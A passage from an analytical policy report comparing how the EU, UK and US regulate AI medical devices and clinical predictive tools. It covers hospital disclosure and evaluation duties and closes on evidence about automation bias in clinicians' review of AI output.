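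Many products have not yet been through this process. Notified bodies have limited capacity, and the EU has let products approved under the older, looser system stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). A product loses this protection if its maker significantly changes its design or purpose, which gives companies a reason not to improve older models.

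### One tool under both systems

Aidoc's software for flagging brain aneurysms shows how the two systems differ. The European column below applies the Regulation to the claims Aidoc made to the FDA and does not describe Aidoc's European certificate.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Class | II | IIa, IIb or III, depending on how one reads Rule 11 |
| Reviewer | The FDA | A notified body that the maker chooses |
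| Evidence | Equivalence to a predicate, with a test on 544 stored scans | A clinical evaluation of the device's own benefits and risks |
| Public record | A summary of the comparison and the test results | A database entry, plus a summary of the clinical evidence if the device is in class III |
| Monitoring | Generally no duty to measure performance | A surveillance plan and regular safety reports |
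| Deadline for reporting a death | 30 days | 10 days |

The class of Aidoc's software is uncertain because Rule 11 classifies software by the worst result that a decision based on it could have. The software affects only which scan a specialist reads first, which suggests class IIa. But a late reading could give an aneurysm time to burst, which suggests class III. The maker proposes a class, and the notified body can disagree. Notified bodies examine the technical file of every class III device but only a sample of the files for class IIa and IIb devices.

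The European evidence rules offer some protection against the gradual decline in device quality that a chain of predicates allows. A maker must compare its device with current medical practice, and it can use another product's clinical data only if it shows close equivalence and has access to that data. But the evaluation can still rest on stored scans, so a CE mark is no better proof than a 510(k) clearance that a device improves patient outcomes.

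The US system makes more information public. Anyone can look up the sensitivity and specificity that Aidoc reported to the FDA. Unless the device were in class III, a European hospital would have to ask the company for the equivalent figures or read the American summary.

European makers have heavier duties after sale. They must collect data on their devices in use and write a safety report every year for classes IIb and III, or every two years for class IIa. They must also tell the authorities about a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents. This could expose a gradual loss of accuracy that would not show up in any single accident report, but only if someone recognizes a missed cancer as an incident. The maker also decides in its own plan what counts as a significant rise.

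### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and if device law requires a notified body to check the device. This covers most software in class IIa and above. The maker then has to meet the AI Act's requirements as well as those of device law.

Device law does not deal specifically with training data. The AI Act requires training and testing data to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the patients and hospitals the product will serve, and makers must check the data for bias. Checking for bias can require information such as ethnicity, which EU privacy law protects closely, so the Act lets makers process such information to find and correct bias if other data would not be enough. They must delete it afterwards.

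High-risk systems must also log events automatically, and hospitals must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These logs could supply much of the information missing from the reports on the TruDi surgical system, although the Act lets the maker decide most of what they record.

For human oversight, the maker must design the product so that a person can interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under the Act, overseers should be aware of automation bias. Hospitals must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority.

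The monitoring duties do the most to address a gap that exists in US law, where a hospital can know that its patients have changed without having to tell anyone. Makers must collect performance data throughout the product's life. Hospitals must monitor the system, report problems to the maker, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk.

A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large firm. The fine does not compensate injured patients, who would have to seek compensation under other law, such as the EU's Product Liability Directive. The Act does well on the six questions that separate a requirement from a principle, except the one about thresholds. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the detail to technical standards, which are late.

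### The delay to 2028

None of these high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, 2026. It postponed the duties for AI in medical devices by a year, to August 2, 2028, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Lawmakers cited missing standards and delays in setting up national oversight bodies. Most of the Act's transparency rules kept their original date of August 2, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They require, for example, that a chatbot make clear to patients that it is a machine.

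The omnibus clarified a grace period for systems already on the market, described in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. If a maker sells at least one unit before the deadline, later units of the same type are exempt until the maker significantly changes the design. Like the older device rules, this favors companies that leave their models unchanged. A hospital could buy a tool in 2030 whose maker had never had to meet the AI Act's data requirements.

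Notified bodies that already check devices may assess high-risk AI under certain conditions for 18 months from July 27, 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties start, so by then they will need a separate designation under the AI Act. The omnibus lets them apply for both designations at once where device law provides for it.

### Will the duties ever apply to devices?

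Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. Medical devices are in Section A, whose products must meet the high-risk duties directly. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products under Section B, and the EU plans to write matching requirements into each product's own law later.

The European Parliament voted by a large majority on March 26, 2026, to move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, Medical Device Network reported. Member states resisted, and a negotiating note from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents their governments, recorded "no support" for moving every product law to Section B. The final deal moved machinery to Section B but kept medical devices in Section A. As a smaller concession to device makers, the European Commission must specify by August 2, 2027, which of the Act's duties it will limit because other law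 already protects people equally well.

The question is still open because the Commission had also proposed the same move in a different bill. Its revision of the device regulations, published on December 16, 2025, would shift devices to Section B, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). The bill would also amend the annex that contains Rule 11. According to the Council of the EU's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), several governments supported one set of rules for AI devices, though some wanted stronger powers to set AI requirements within device law. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that Parliament's health committee has since kept most of the proposal. The Council adopted its own position on December 8, 2026, and the full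 Parliament aims to vote in early 2027. The two must then agree on a text, which could remove the AI Act's duties from devices before those duties take effect.

The Commission can use the omnibus concession only to limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which bind makers and their suppliers, so hospitals would keep their duties under Article 26 to oversee, monitor and suspend a system. A move to Section B would remove Article 26 too. The requirements that the EU intends to carry over into product law correspond to Articles 8 to 15, which concern system design. Unless lawmakers add hospital duties to the revision, the EU would lose the part of the AI Act that US law most clearly lacks.

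### Industry's complaint and the replies

MedTech Europe, the device makers' trade association, argues that the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation impose overlapping obligations, and that AI requirements for devices belong in device law. According to Donawa, a medical device consultancy, the association was disappointed that industrial AI received an exemption while medical technology did not.

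The complaint that the AI Act duplicates device law is strongest for paperwork. A device maker already runs a quality system, manages risks and monitors its products, and gains little from documenting this again under a second law. The omnibus partly addresses the problem by letting a maker fold the AI Act's quality requirements into its existing system. The complaint is weaker for training data, logging and hospital duties, where the AI Act adds requirements that device law mostly leaves out.

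TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of testing organizations, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the Council's position means fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. The association's members sell such checks. It proposes instead lighter and cheaper reviews for makers with a proven record.

Patients have no such stake, and the clearest account of what they want comes from the UK, where the MHRA's independent commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, including patients, clinicians and companies. It found broad support for AI in health care, provided there are strong safety standards, meaningful human oversight and openness about when AI is in use. In workshops, 78 members of the public put accuracy first and said AI should not lead to worse care for any group. These priorities are close to the aims of the AI Act's rules on data and oversight, which is a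 reason to keep those rules. The workshops did not set out to answer whether the rules belong in one law or two.

The AI Act would not satisfy all of these patients. It requires that people be told when a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them, but only for a separate list of uses, such as hiring and credit, that does not include every medical device.

### The UK's older rules

Northern Ireland follows the current EU rules on devices, but Great Britain uses regulations from 2002 based on the EU's old directives, so Rule 11 does not apply there. Software that needs a notified body in the EU may therefore be a class I product in Great Britain, where its maker simply registers it with the MHRA. The commission found that many AI products reach the market this way, leaving a limited understanding of their risks and benefits, HTN reported. For higher classes, makers use approved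 bodies, the British counterpart of notified bodies.

Britain also relies heavily on foreign reviews. Rules made in 2023 let companies sell devices in Great Britain until June 2030 if they carry a CE mark under the current EU Regulation, and the MHRA has since proposed to accept the marks indefinitely. It also plans a route for devices that regulators in the United States, Canada and Australia have authorized. This saves the MHRA from repeating work and gets products to patients sooner, but it also exposes Britain to the weaknesses of other systems. If the EU moves devices out of the AI Act's direct reach, British patients will use products built to the new EU standard without Britain having made any decision about the change.

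### What the AI Airlock found

The AI Airlock is the MHRA's sandbox, where companies test products with the regulator's help to find out where existing rules do not fit. The first round received 40 applications and ended in March 2025. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) covers the four products that completed it.

AutoMedica's SmartGuideline answers clinicians' questions by retrieving relevant passages from national clinical guidelines and giving them to a language model, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. On 436 medical questions, it produced no hallucinations (plausible but false statements), while a baseline model produced 23. However, zero errors in 436 answers is still statistically compatible with a true rate of about 0.7%, or one error in 145 answers, and a busy hospital would reach 145 answers quickly.

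Philips used a language model to generate 4,000 synthetic radiology reports for testing its software. The MHRA found no guidance on how to validate synthetic text. It also worried about using one language model to grade another's output, since both may make the same mistakes.

Newton's Tree tested a dashboard that tracks the quality of incoming images, the AI's outputs and how often staff agree with them. In an interim analysis of chest X-ray software, readers in Glasgow increasingly agreed with the AI over time, while agreement in Leeds stayed about the same. The MHRA suggests automation bias as an explanation for the rise in Glasgow. The Glasgow readers were all trainees, some working nights, whereas three of the four in Leeds had over ten years' experience and all four worked office hours. With four readers per site, one person could have produced the trend, and the trainees may have learned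 when the software was right. The project also found no reliable way to decide how much agreement is too much, so hospitals can see a trend on the dashboard but cannot tell from it when to act.

The second round tested seven products. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes a problem for any system that regulates software by its intended use. One of the products, TORTUS, is an AI scribe intended for documentation. Without active safeguards, about 39% of its notes from real consultations contained material outside that purpose, and with them 20% did. The MHRA is concerned that a scribe could drift into giving diagnostic advice, which would make it a medical device even though its maker never claimed that use, and a disclaimer does not prevent this.

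One of the two TORTUS safeguards, designed to stop people from manipulating the software, worked in the laboratory but made no significant difference in real use because clinicians were not trying to manipulate it. The other, which removes hallucinated content, worked in both settings. Experts advising the MHRA concluded that a company can pass tests for situations that rarely occur and still overlook the variety of ordinary clinical practice.

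These studies are small, and the companies ran much of the testing on their own products. They are better evidence of gaps in the rules than of the safety of any product. One gap is that UK law does not formally provide for predetermined change control plans, although the MHRA has published principles for them.

### The National Commission's recommendations

The MHRA's commission called for evidence between December 2025 and February 2026. Of 761 responses, 73% disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance, according to HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who answer such calls tend to have complaints, so the figure does not measure general opinion.

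The commission published its final report on September 10, 2026. Its most original proposal is staged authorization, which the commission compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. Selected hospitals would use a new model under close supervision, and its maker would get fuller authorization only after showing that the model worked there. The proposal resembles the idea of US clearances that lapse without confirmatory data, but it would limit early use more tightly. It needs enough hospitals that can supervise a new model. The chief executive of the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, called the capacity and skills of the National Health Service "the real test".

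Other recommendations respond to specific weaknesses in the present rules:

- Some self-declared class I products should face more than registration before hospitals use them.
- The MHRA should be able to authorize planned changes to a model in advance.
- Makers should report more regularly on performance, including any decline.
- Contracts should state which risk controls the maker and the health care provider each take on.
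- The public should be able to search for safety information on a particular device, including reported incidents.

The published summaries specify who should act and include fines for manufacturers as a penalty for failure. They give no performance thresholds or dates, which the MHRA would have to set in regulations or guidance. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare was only advisory. When the government published the commission's *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026), it promised a separate response on which recommendations it would take forward.

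## What hospitals are told, and what they check

US hospitals have no general federal duty to test the clinical AI they buy, and much of what they know about it comes from the seller. Since January 2025, a federal rule has required vendors of certified health record systems to disclose a fixed set of facts about their predictive tools. That requirement ends on December 28, 2026, after which hospitals will depend on their contracts, voluntary standards and their own tests.

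### The 2023 disclosure rule

ONC, the federal office that certifies health record systems, finalized the disclosure rule, known as HTI-1 (Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability), in December 2023. It covers software that learns from training data and gives a prediction, classification or recommendation to support a decision, such as a sepsis alert or a readmission risk score. The vendor has to show users 31 facts about each tool, called source attributes. Many people call the set an AI model card.

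| Subject | Number of facts | What the vendor has to state |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and output | 4 | Who built the tool, who paid for it and what its output means |
| Purpose | 4 | The intended use, patients and users, and the tool's role in the decision |
| Cautions | 2 | Uses to avoid, and known risks and limits |
| Training data and inputs | 4 | Whose data trained the model, and whether it uses inputs such as race or sex |
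| Fairness | 2 | How the developer tried to prevent bias |
| Outside validation | 4 | Who tested the tool on data from elsewhere, and how |
| Performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness results, and any studies of patients' outcomes |
| Monitoring | 4 | How often someone rechecks the tool, and its results on local data |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects problems |

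If nobody has validated the tool on outside data or studied its effect on patients, the vendor can comply with the rule by marking that information as unavailable. The rule also sets no minimum accuracy, so a vendor can disclose a poor result and keep selling the tool.

The facts hospitals are given can still expose a serious flaw. In 2019 *Science* published a study of an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's future costs and treated them as a measure of medical need. Black patients often had less access to care and therefore lower costs, so it underestimated how ill they were. A hospital committee that read "predicted cost" in the output description could have asked why the tool predicted spending instead of illness.

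HTI-1 also requires vendors to analyze and reduce the risks of their predictive tools, including inaccuracy, bias and threats to privacy, and to publish a summary of how they do it. Few other federal rules require developers to keep monitoring tools that the FDA does not regulate.

Both duties apply only to tools that a vendor supplies as part of its certified product. That includes another company's model if the vendor has explicitly offered customers the means to use it, according to ONC's *Decision support interventions*. If a hospital buys a startup's tool separately, the record system only has to give certain staff a place to enter and edit the information themselves, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024).

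### Why ONC dropped it

ONC finalized a second rule, HTI-5, on October 26, 2026. It removes 14 of the certification program's 60 criteria and revises seven others (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). It also ends both AI duties. The government expects the rule to save $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). That figure covers the whole rule, so it does not show what the model cards cost.

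ONC gave its fullest reasoning in the proposed rule, which the Federal Register (2025) published on December 29. President Trump had revoked the executive orders on AI and racial equity that HTI-1 cited, and a new order told agencies to remove obstacles to AI development. ONC then made four arguments about the rule itself:

- Vendors reported that most clinicians lack the time or the technical background to use the information. ONC had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one source attribute.
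- The expected benefits had not appeared. In HTI-1, ONC had estimated that disclosure would save up to $3 billion over ten years by steering hospitals to better sepsis models.
- The rule bound certified vendors but not the many other companies selling similar AI, and ONC lacked the authority to cover them.
- Vendors said the requirements were a burden that slowed innovation.

The first argument is weaker than it sounds. ONC did not require vendors to count how often anyone opened the information, so there is little reason to expect public evidence of use. The requirement was also less than a year old. The claim that clinicians were not reading the cards came from the companies that had to produce them.

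The second argument has stronger support. After eight months of mandatory disclosure, more than 100 health care organizations still used the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Many may have kept it for reasons such as the work of switching, but ONC's forecast assumed that better information would be enough to change which models hospitals used.

ONC's third point is factually correct, since a hospital could get 31 facts about its record vendor's sepsis score and none about a startup's competing product. But this uneven coverage mattered less than the vendors suggested, because hospitals get most of their predictive tools from their record vendors.

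### The objections

*Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a Nonalgorithmic blog post on the final rule, reports that most people who commented on the model cards opposed removing them. Some pointed out that the cards were mainly for hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software, and only secondarily for a nurse on a night shift. This is the best reply to ONC's first argument. Few patients read the technical file on a drug either, but pharmacists and hospital drug committees do.

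Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, made the most detailed case against the change in a February letter from the California Department of Justice (2026). In 2022 his office began asking California hospitals how they dealt with racial bias in software they bought. Many said they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was fair and could not see how the vendor had built it. Some had removed race from their data without checking whether that reduced bias. The letter also describes a model at the University of California, San Francisco, that predicted which patients would miss appointments so that clinics could double-book those slots. Clinics using it double-booked poor and marginalized patients more often than others.

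This evidence supports a need for information, but it is weaker evidence that the model cards met that need. The inquiry began more than two years before vendors had to produce the cards, and the letter gives no count of the hospitals that answered. Bonta also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 responses rated transparency as important. Thirty-six health systems had adopted the coalition's own voluntary model card, which is better evidence because adopting a card takes more work than answering a survey.

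Bonta would answer vendors' complaints about the cards by improving them. A shorter card, or one written for purchasing committees, might have met ONC's concern while giving up less. The letter also mentions an AI company that settled with Texas in 2024 over allegedly false claims to hospitals about its products. That case supports disclosure, but it also shows a limit of HTI-1, because vendors supply the facts on the cards and certification does not involve anyone rerunning the model to check them.

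The letter's most practical objection concerns discrimination law. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids health care providers to discriminate, and its regulations require them to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, sex, age or disability as inputs. The model card provides this information. After December 28, hospitals still have this duty, but vendors no longer have to give them the information.

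ONC nevertheless relies on that same law. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC reasoned in the final rule that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. But many tools built into health records fall outside the FDA's authority because they qualify as decision support, and the nondiscrimination rule binds the hospital, not the developer. If a risk score never goes to the FDA, neither the agency nor the nondiscrimination rule requires the vendor to tell a hospital how accurate the score is.

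HTI-5 is also inconsistent about which buyers need protection. ONC had also proposed to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria, but kept them after most commenters objected. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026) reports that small and rural providers were the most worried, because they have the least power to get such features into a contract. Gayed, an investment writer who favors the rule, thinks ONC was right to keep federal rules for security, which buyers cannot easily verify, and to leave AI disclosure to the market. But a rural hospital cannot easily verify a model's training data either.

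The EHR Association (2026), the trade body for electronic health record vendors, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations.

### What a contract has to cover

A hospital that wants the 31 facts after December 28 will have to write them into its purchase agreement. Nonalgorithmic recommends asking for them again with every update, because a card describes one version of a model. The hospital also needs things that HTI-1 never provided:

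- test results on the hospital's own past patients before staff see any alerts, with separate figures for the main patient groups;
- a copy of the tool's scores, so that the hospital can match them with what happened to patients;
- notice before the model changes, and time to test the new version while the old one keeps running;
- a stated fall in accuracy at which the vendor must fix the tool or the hospital may stop paying for it.

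A contract can handle the last item better than HTI-1, because the two parties can agree on a threshold that suits the hospital's patients and a financial penalty for missing it. A national rule would struggle to do this.

Medicare's experience as a customer shows why such terms are useful. Its WISeR pilot uses AI from six vendors to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In the first three months, CMS sent compliance demands to four of the six over problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. CMS found these problems because it checked the vendors' work and could hold them to their obligations. It did not announce the problems, so other buyers did not learn about them until the records came out.

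Few hospitals have Medicare's bargaining power. Epic, Oracle and MEDITECH supply most US health record systems, and replacing one is a huge project. A small hospital dissatisfied with its vendor's answers about a sepsis score cannot credibly threaten to switch. Large health systems may negotiate good terms, but nothing requires vendors to offer the same terms to smaller customers.

### Voluntary standards

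When the health department asked for comments on its AI strategy, health care organizations requested help with governance and with evaluating tools, as Olsen (2026) reported in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*. The most influential help so far comes from the Joint Commission, working with CHAI.

In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, a short guidance document for health care organizations of every size. It covers governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. The guidance recommends, for example, that hospitals set up a formal structure for overseeing AI and, where appropriate, tell patients when AI directly affects their care. It also recommends asking vendors how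 they tested a tool and whether the test patients resembled the hospital's own.

The guidance is voluntary, and a hospital that ignores it keeps its accreditation. The two organizations planned from the start to follow it with playbooks for putting it into practice, which came out in 2026. The certification, also voluntary, followed in June. It assesses an organization's processes and does not certify any product. A certified hospital has shown that it has a way of choosing and monitoring AI, but it could still be using a sepsis model that misses most cases. Patients could easily mistake the certificate for a judgment on the software.

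Certifying a hospital's process rather than the AI product is defensible, because a tool that works in one hospital may fail in another, and a product certificate would go out of date with the next update. A hospital with a good process can find out whether the tool works there. But the certificate's value depends on the tests the process requires. The Joint Commission earns money from certification, and CHAI's members include companies that sell AI, so neither has much reason to set a standard that few applicants could meet.

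### Three provisions and the six questions

The table assesses the disclosure rule in HTI-1 and two parts of the 2025 guidance against the six questions that separate a requirement from a principle.

| Question | HTI-1: disclosure | Guidance: quality monitoring | Guidance: safety events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | The record vendor | The hospital | The hospital |
| On what data? | 31 listed facts about each tool | Measures that the hospital chooses | Errors and near misses involving AI |
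| Against what threshold? | None | None | None |
| By when? | From January 2025, with regular updates | Regularly, and more closely for riskier tools | No deadline |
| Reporting to whom? | The tool's users | The hospital's leaders and the vendor | An independent patient-safety body, in confidence |
| With what consequence? | The vendor can lose its certification | None | None |

HTI-1 comes closest to passing because it addresses every question except the one about a threshold. The monitoring provision fails because it specifies who should act and who should be told about problems, but not what to measure or how often. Two hospitals could both comply with it while one checked its sepsis alert against confirmed cases every month and the other checked once a year how often staff clicked on it.

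The provision on safety events also fails, though part of the failure is deliberate, because people report mistakes more readily when nobody will punish them. Many hospitals already report other kinds of error in confidence for that reason. The lack of a reporting threshold is a bigger problem here, because a single missed alert rarely stands out and the hospital has to decide for itself when several misses are worth reporting.

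HTI-1 was also specific, but not clearly useful. If ONC is right that hardly anyone read the cards, the 31 facts the rule required about each tool improved few decisions. The guidance addresses the people who could act on that information but does not tell them what would count as a bad result. An obvious next step would have been to combine the two, requiring vendors to supply the facts and accredited hospitals to show what they did with them. HTI-5 instead removes the vendor requirement just as the voluntary guidance for hospitals begins.

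### What hospitals say they check

*Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) provides the standard figures on local testing, based on 2,425 hospitals that responded to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. Of these hospitals, 65% used AI or predictive models. Among those that did, 79% had models from their electronic health record vendor, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had evaluated them for bias on such data.

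Of the hospitals that responded, about 40% used predictive models and had checked their accuracy locally, 25% used them without that check, and 35% did not use them. Hospitals with high operating margins, those in larger systems, and those that built their own models were more likely to evaluate them.

ONC published newer figures from the same survey in September 2025, in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023–2024*. The share of hospitals using predictive AI rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. Of the hospitals using it in 2024, 82% reported evaluating their tools for accuracy, 74% reported evaluating them for bias, and 79% reported evaluating or monitoring them after introduction. These rates are much higher than those of Nong and colleagues, but the two may not be comparable, because the earlier figures count only tests on a health system's own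 data.

Both are also self-reported. One person usually answers for the whole hospital, and "evaluated" could mean a careful study of 5,000 patients or a brief look at the vendor's slides. A 2025 survey of 233 health systems by the Healthcare Financial Management Association and the research firm Eliciting Insights had less favorable results. It found that 88% used AI, but only 18% had mature governance and a fully formed AI strategy.

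Rich hospitals use predictive AI much more than poor ones. In ONC's 2024 data, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used it, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Use also differed by vendor, with 90% of hospitals on the leading vendor's record system using predictive AI, compared with 50% of the others. Poorer hospitals therefore miss the benefits of good tools more often, and they are less likely to test the tools they do buy.

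Money explains part of this, since evaluation needs data analysts and clinicians' time, but small hospitals also have a statistical problem that a grant for a data analyst would not solve. Detecting a fall in a tool's sensitivity from 90% to 80% takes about 69 confirmed cases, as calculated earlier. If 2% of patients have the condition, a hospital with 40,000 admissions a year sees that many cases in about a month, while a hospital with 1,000 admissions a year needs about three and a half years.

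Small hospitals could pool their results, or vendors could give each of them results from similar hospitals. HTI-1 came close to the second option because it called for vendors to supply external validation and details of the patients included. This information was most useful to hospitals that could never produce it themselves, but those hospitals were also the least likely to have staff with time to read it. A regional network or state hospital association could read it for many hospitals at once, if vendors still supplied it.

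### Whether patients do better

Angus and colleagues, reporting on the JAMA Summit, found that most standards for AI in health care cover safety monitoring or compliance with a process, but not whether patients do better. The Joint Commission's guidance mostly fits that description, although it mentions monitoring relevant outcomes. HTI-1 was a partial exception, because one of the 31 facts it required vendors to disclose was a reference to any study of the tool's effect on outcomes such as deaths or length of stay. However, a vendor could state that there was none.

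An accurate tool does not necessarily benefit patients. Suppose a group of hospitals uses a tool that alerts staff to sepsis, and that 1,000 patients develop the condition, of whom 150 would die without the alert (the numbers are invented). The tool flags 600 of the 1,000, a respectable 60%, but doctors are already treating 400 of those, so the alert can help only the other 200. Staff respond quickly for half of them, and earlier antibiotics save four of those 100 patients, reducing deaths from 150 to 146.

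Four lives are well worth saving, but no single hospital could measure the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from *p*₁ = 15% to *p*₂ = 14.6%, researchers need the following number of patients in each of two groups, one with alerts and one without:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 124,000

That is 124,000 patients with sepsis per group, far more than most hospitals will ever treat. A hospital that must show it is doing something will therefore count committee meetings, training sessions and alerts. It can do those things this year, and an inspector can verify them.

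A hospital could still learn a lot from a more modest measure. Among flagged patients whom nobody was yet treating, it could compare the wait for antibiotics with and without an alert. If the alert shortened the average wait by an hour, and waits had a standard deviation of six hours, about 570 such patients in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Faster antibiotics would not prove that the tool reduced deaths, and the hospital would also need to count patients who got antibiotics they did not need. But a tool that does not change the wait is very unlikely to save anyone, and a hospital could learn within a year or two whether the wait had changed.

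Answering larger questions requires many hospitals to share data. Angus and colleagues call for better methods of evaluation, a data infrastructure that lets health systems learn from one another, and incentives to take part. The incentives are the hard part, because a hospital that tests a tool pays the whole cost while every other customer can use the result, and the vendor may prefer not to know the result. Accreditors could change this by asking hospitals to measure one effect of each high-risk tool on patients. That would be harder to satisfy than a requirement to have a committee, and hospitals too small to measure an effect alone would need the option of joining a shared study.

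## Human review as a safeguard

When nobody has tested a tool on a hospital's own patients, the main protection is a clinician who checks each output. Legislators and regulators also rely on that check, because it can be applied to any software and keeps a licensed person responsible. But reviewers can catch mistakes only if they have enough time, information that does not come from the software, the skill to judge the case without it, and the authority to reject its answer.

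### Where the law relies on a reviewer

Congress excluded some decision support software from device law, provided that professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA clears triage software on the understanding that a specialist still reads every scan. Utah's experiment with AI prescription renewals includes physician checks.

Health insurance has similar rules. Under prior authorization, a doctor must get an insurer's approval before a treatment to be sure of coverage. Texas, Arizona and Maryland bar insurers from using AI as the sole basis for denying care as medically unnecessary, according to Solum's *AI Prior Authorization in 2026*, a vendor's blog post. Medicare has a comparable rule in its WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot.

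| Rule | Time | Independent information | Skill | Authority to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA decision-support exclusion | Urgent decisions do not qualify | The basis for the recommendation | Any health care professional | Assumed |
| FDA clearance of scan triage | No minimum | The full scan | A specialist | The specialist's reading decides |
| EU AI Act, from August 2028 for devices | No minimum | Output that the overseer can interpret | Competence and training | Required |
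| WISeR | Decision due in 72 hours, no minimum per case | The records that the doctor submits | Expertise relevant to the service | Yes, but the reviewer's company earns money from denials |

None of these rules sets a minimum time per case, and none requires routine tests of whether reviewers notice the software's errors.

### Clinicians shown wrong advice

The FDA's guidance on decision support cites only one paper on automation bias, a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute, as Cooley points out. Experiments with clinicians now provide better evidence.

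*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating on the standard scale of suspicion, and the radiologists believed that a new AI product had produced it. To build trust, the first 10 suggestions were correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

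| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the advice was bad, even the best group followed it often enough to get most cases wrong. The size of the effect may be different in practice, because the system was simulated and almost a third of its later suggestions were wrong. A real tool should make fewer errors, though reviewers may be less alert to them.

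Experience made more difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers chose it in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. With only 30 readings per group, this is weak evidence that experts are immune to automation bias.

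*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether explanations of a model's output help clinicians. The study gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, their diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. A standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. Among clinicians who also saw an image showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, the biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points. The difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

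The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons in which AI predictions raised the surgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it only to 88.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. This matters for the FDA's exclusion, which relies on such explanations.

Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to see either sound advice from ChatGPT or advice with errors planted in three of six cases. Their accuracy was 84.9% with the sound advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. All of the physicians had taken a course on using AI, so training alone did not prevent this.

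### When review improves the result

Reviewers correct some errors and introduce others. Let *e* be the share of the software's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes:

errors after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

Suppose software is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects half of those but wrongly changes 5% of the other 900. The reviewer removes 50 errors and adds 45, so review barely helps. If better software is wrong in only 20 cases, the same reviewer removes 10 errors and adds 49. Review now nearly triples the number of errors, from 20 to 59. As software improves, a reviewer has to be more careful about overruling it.

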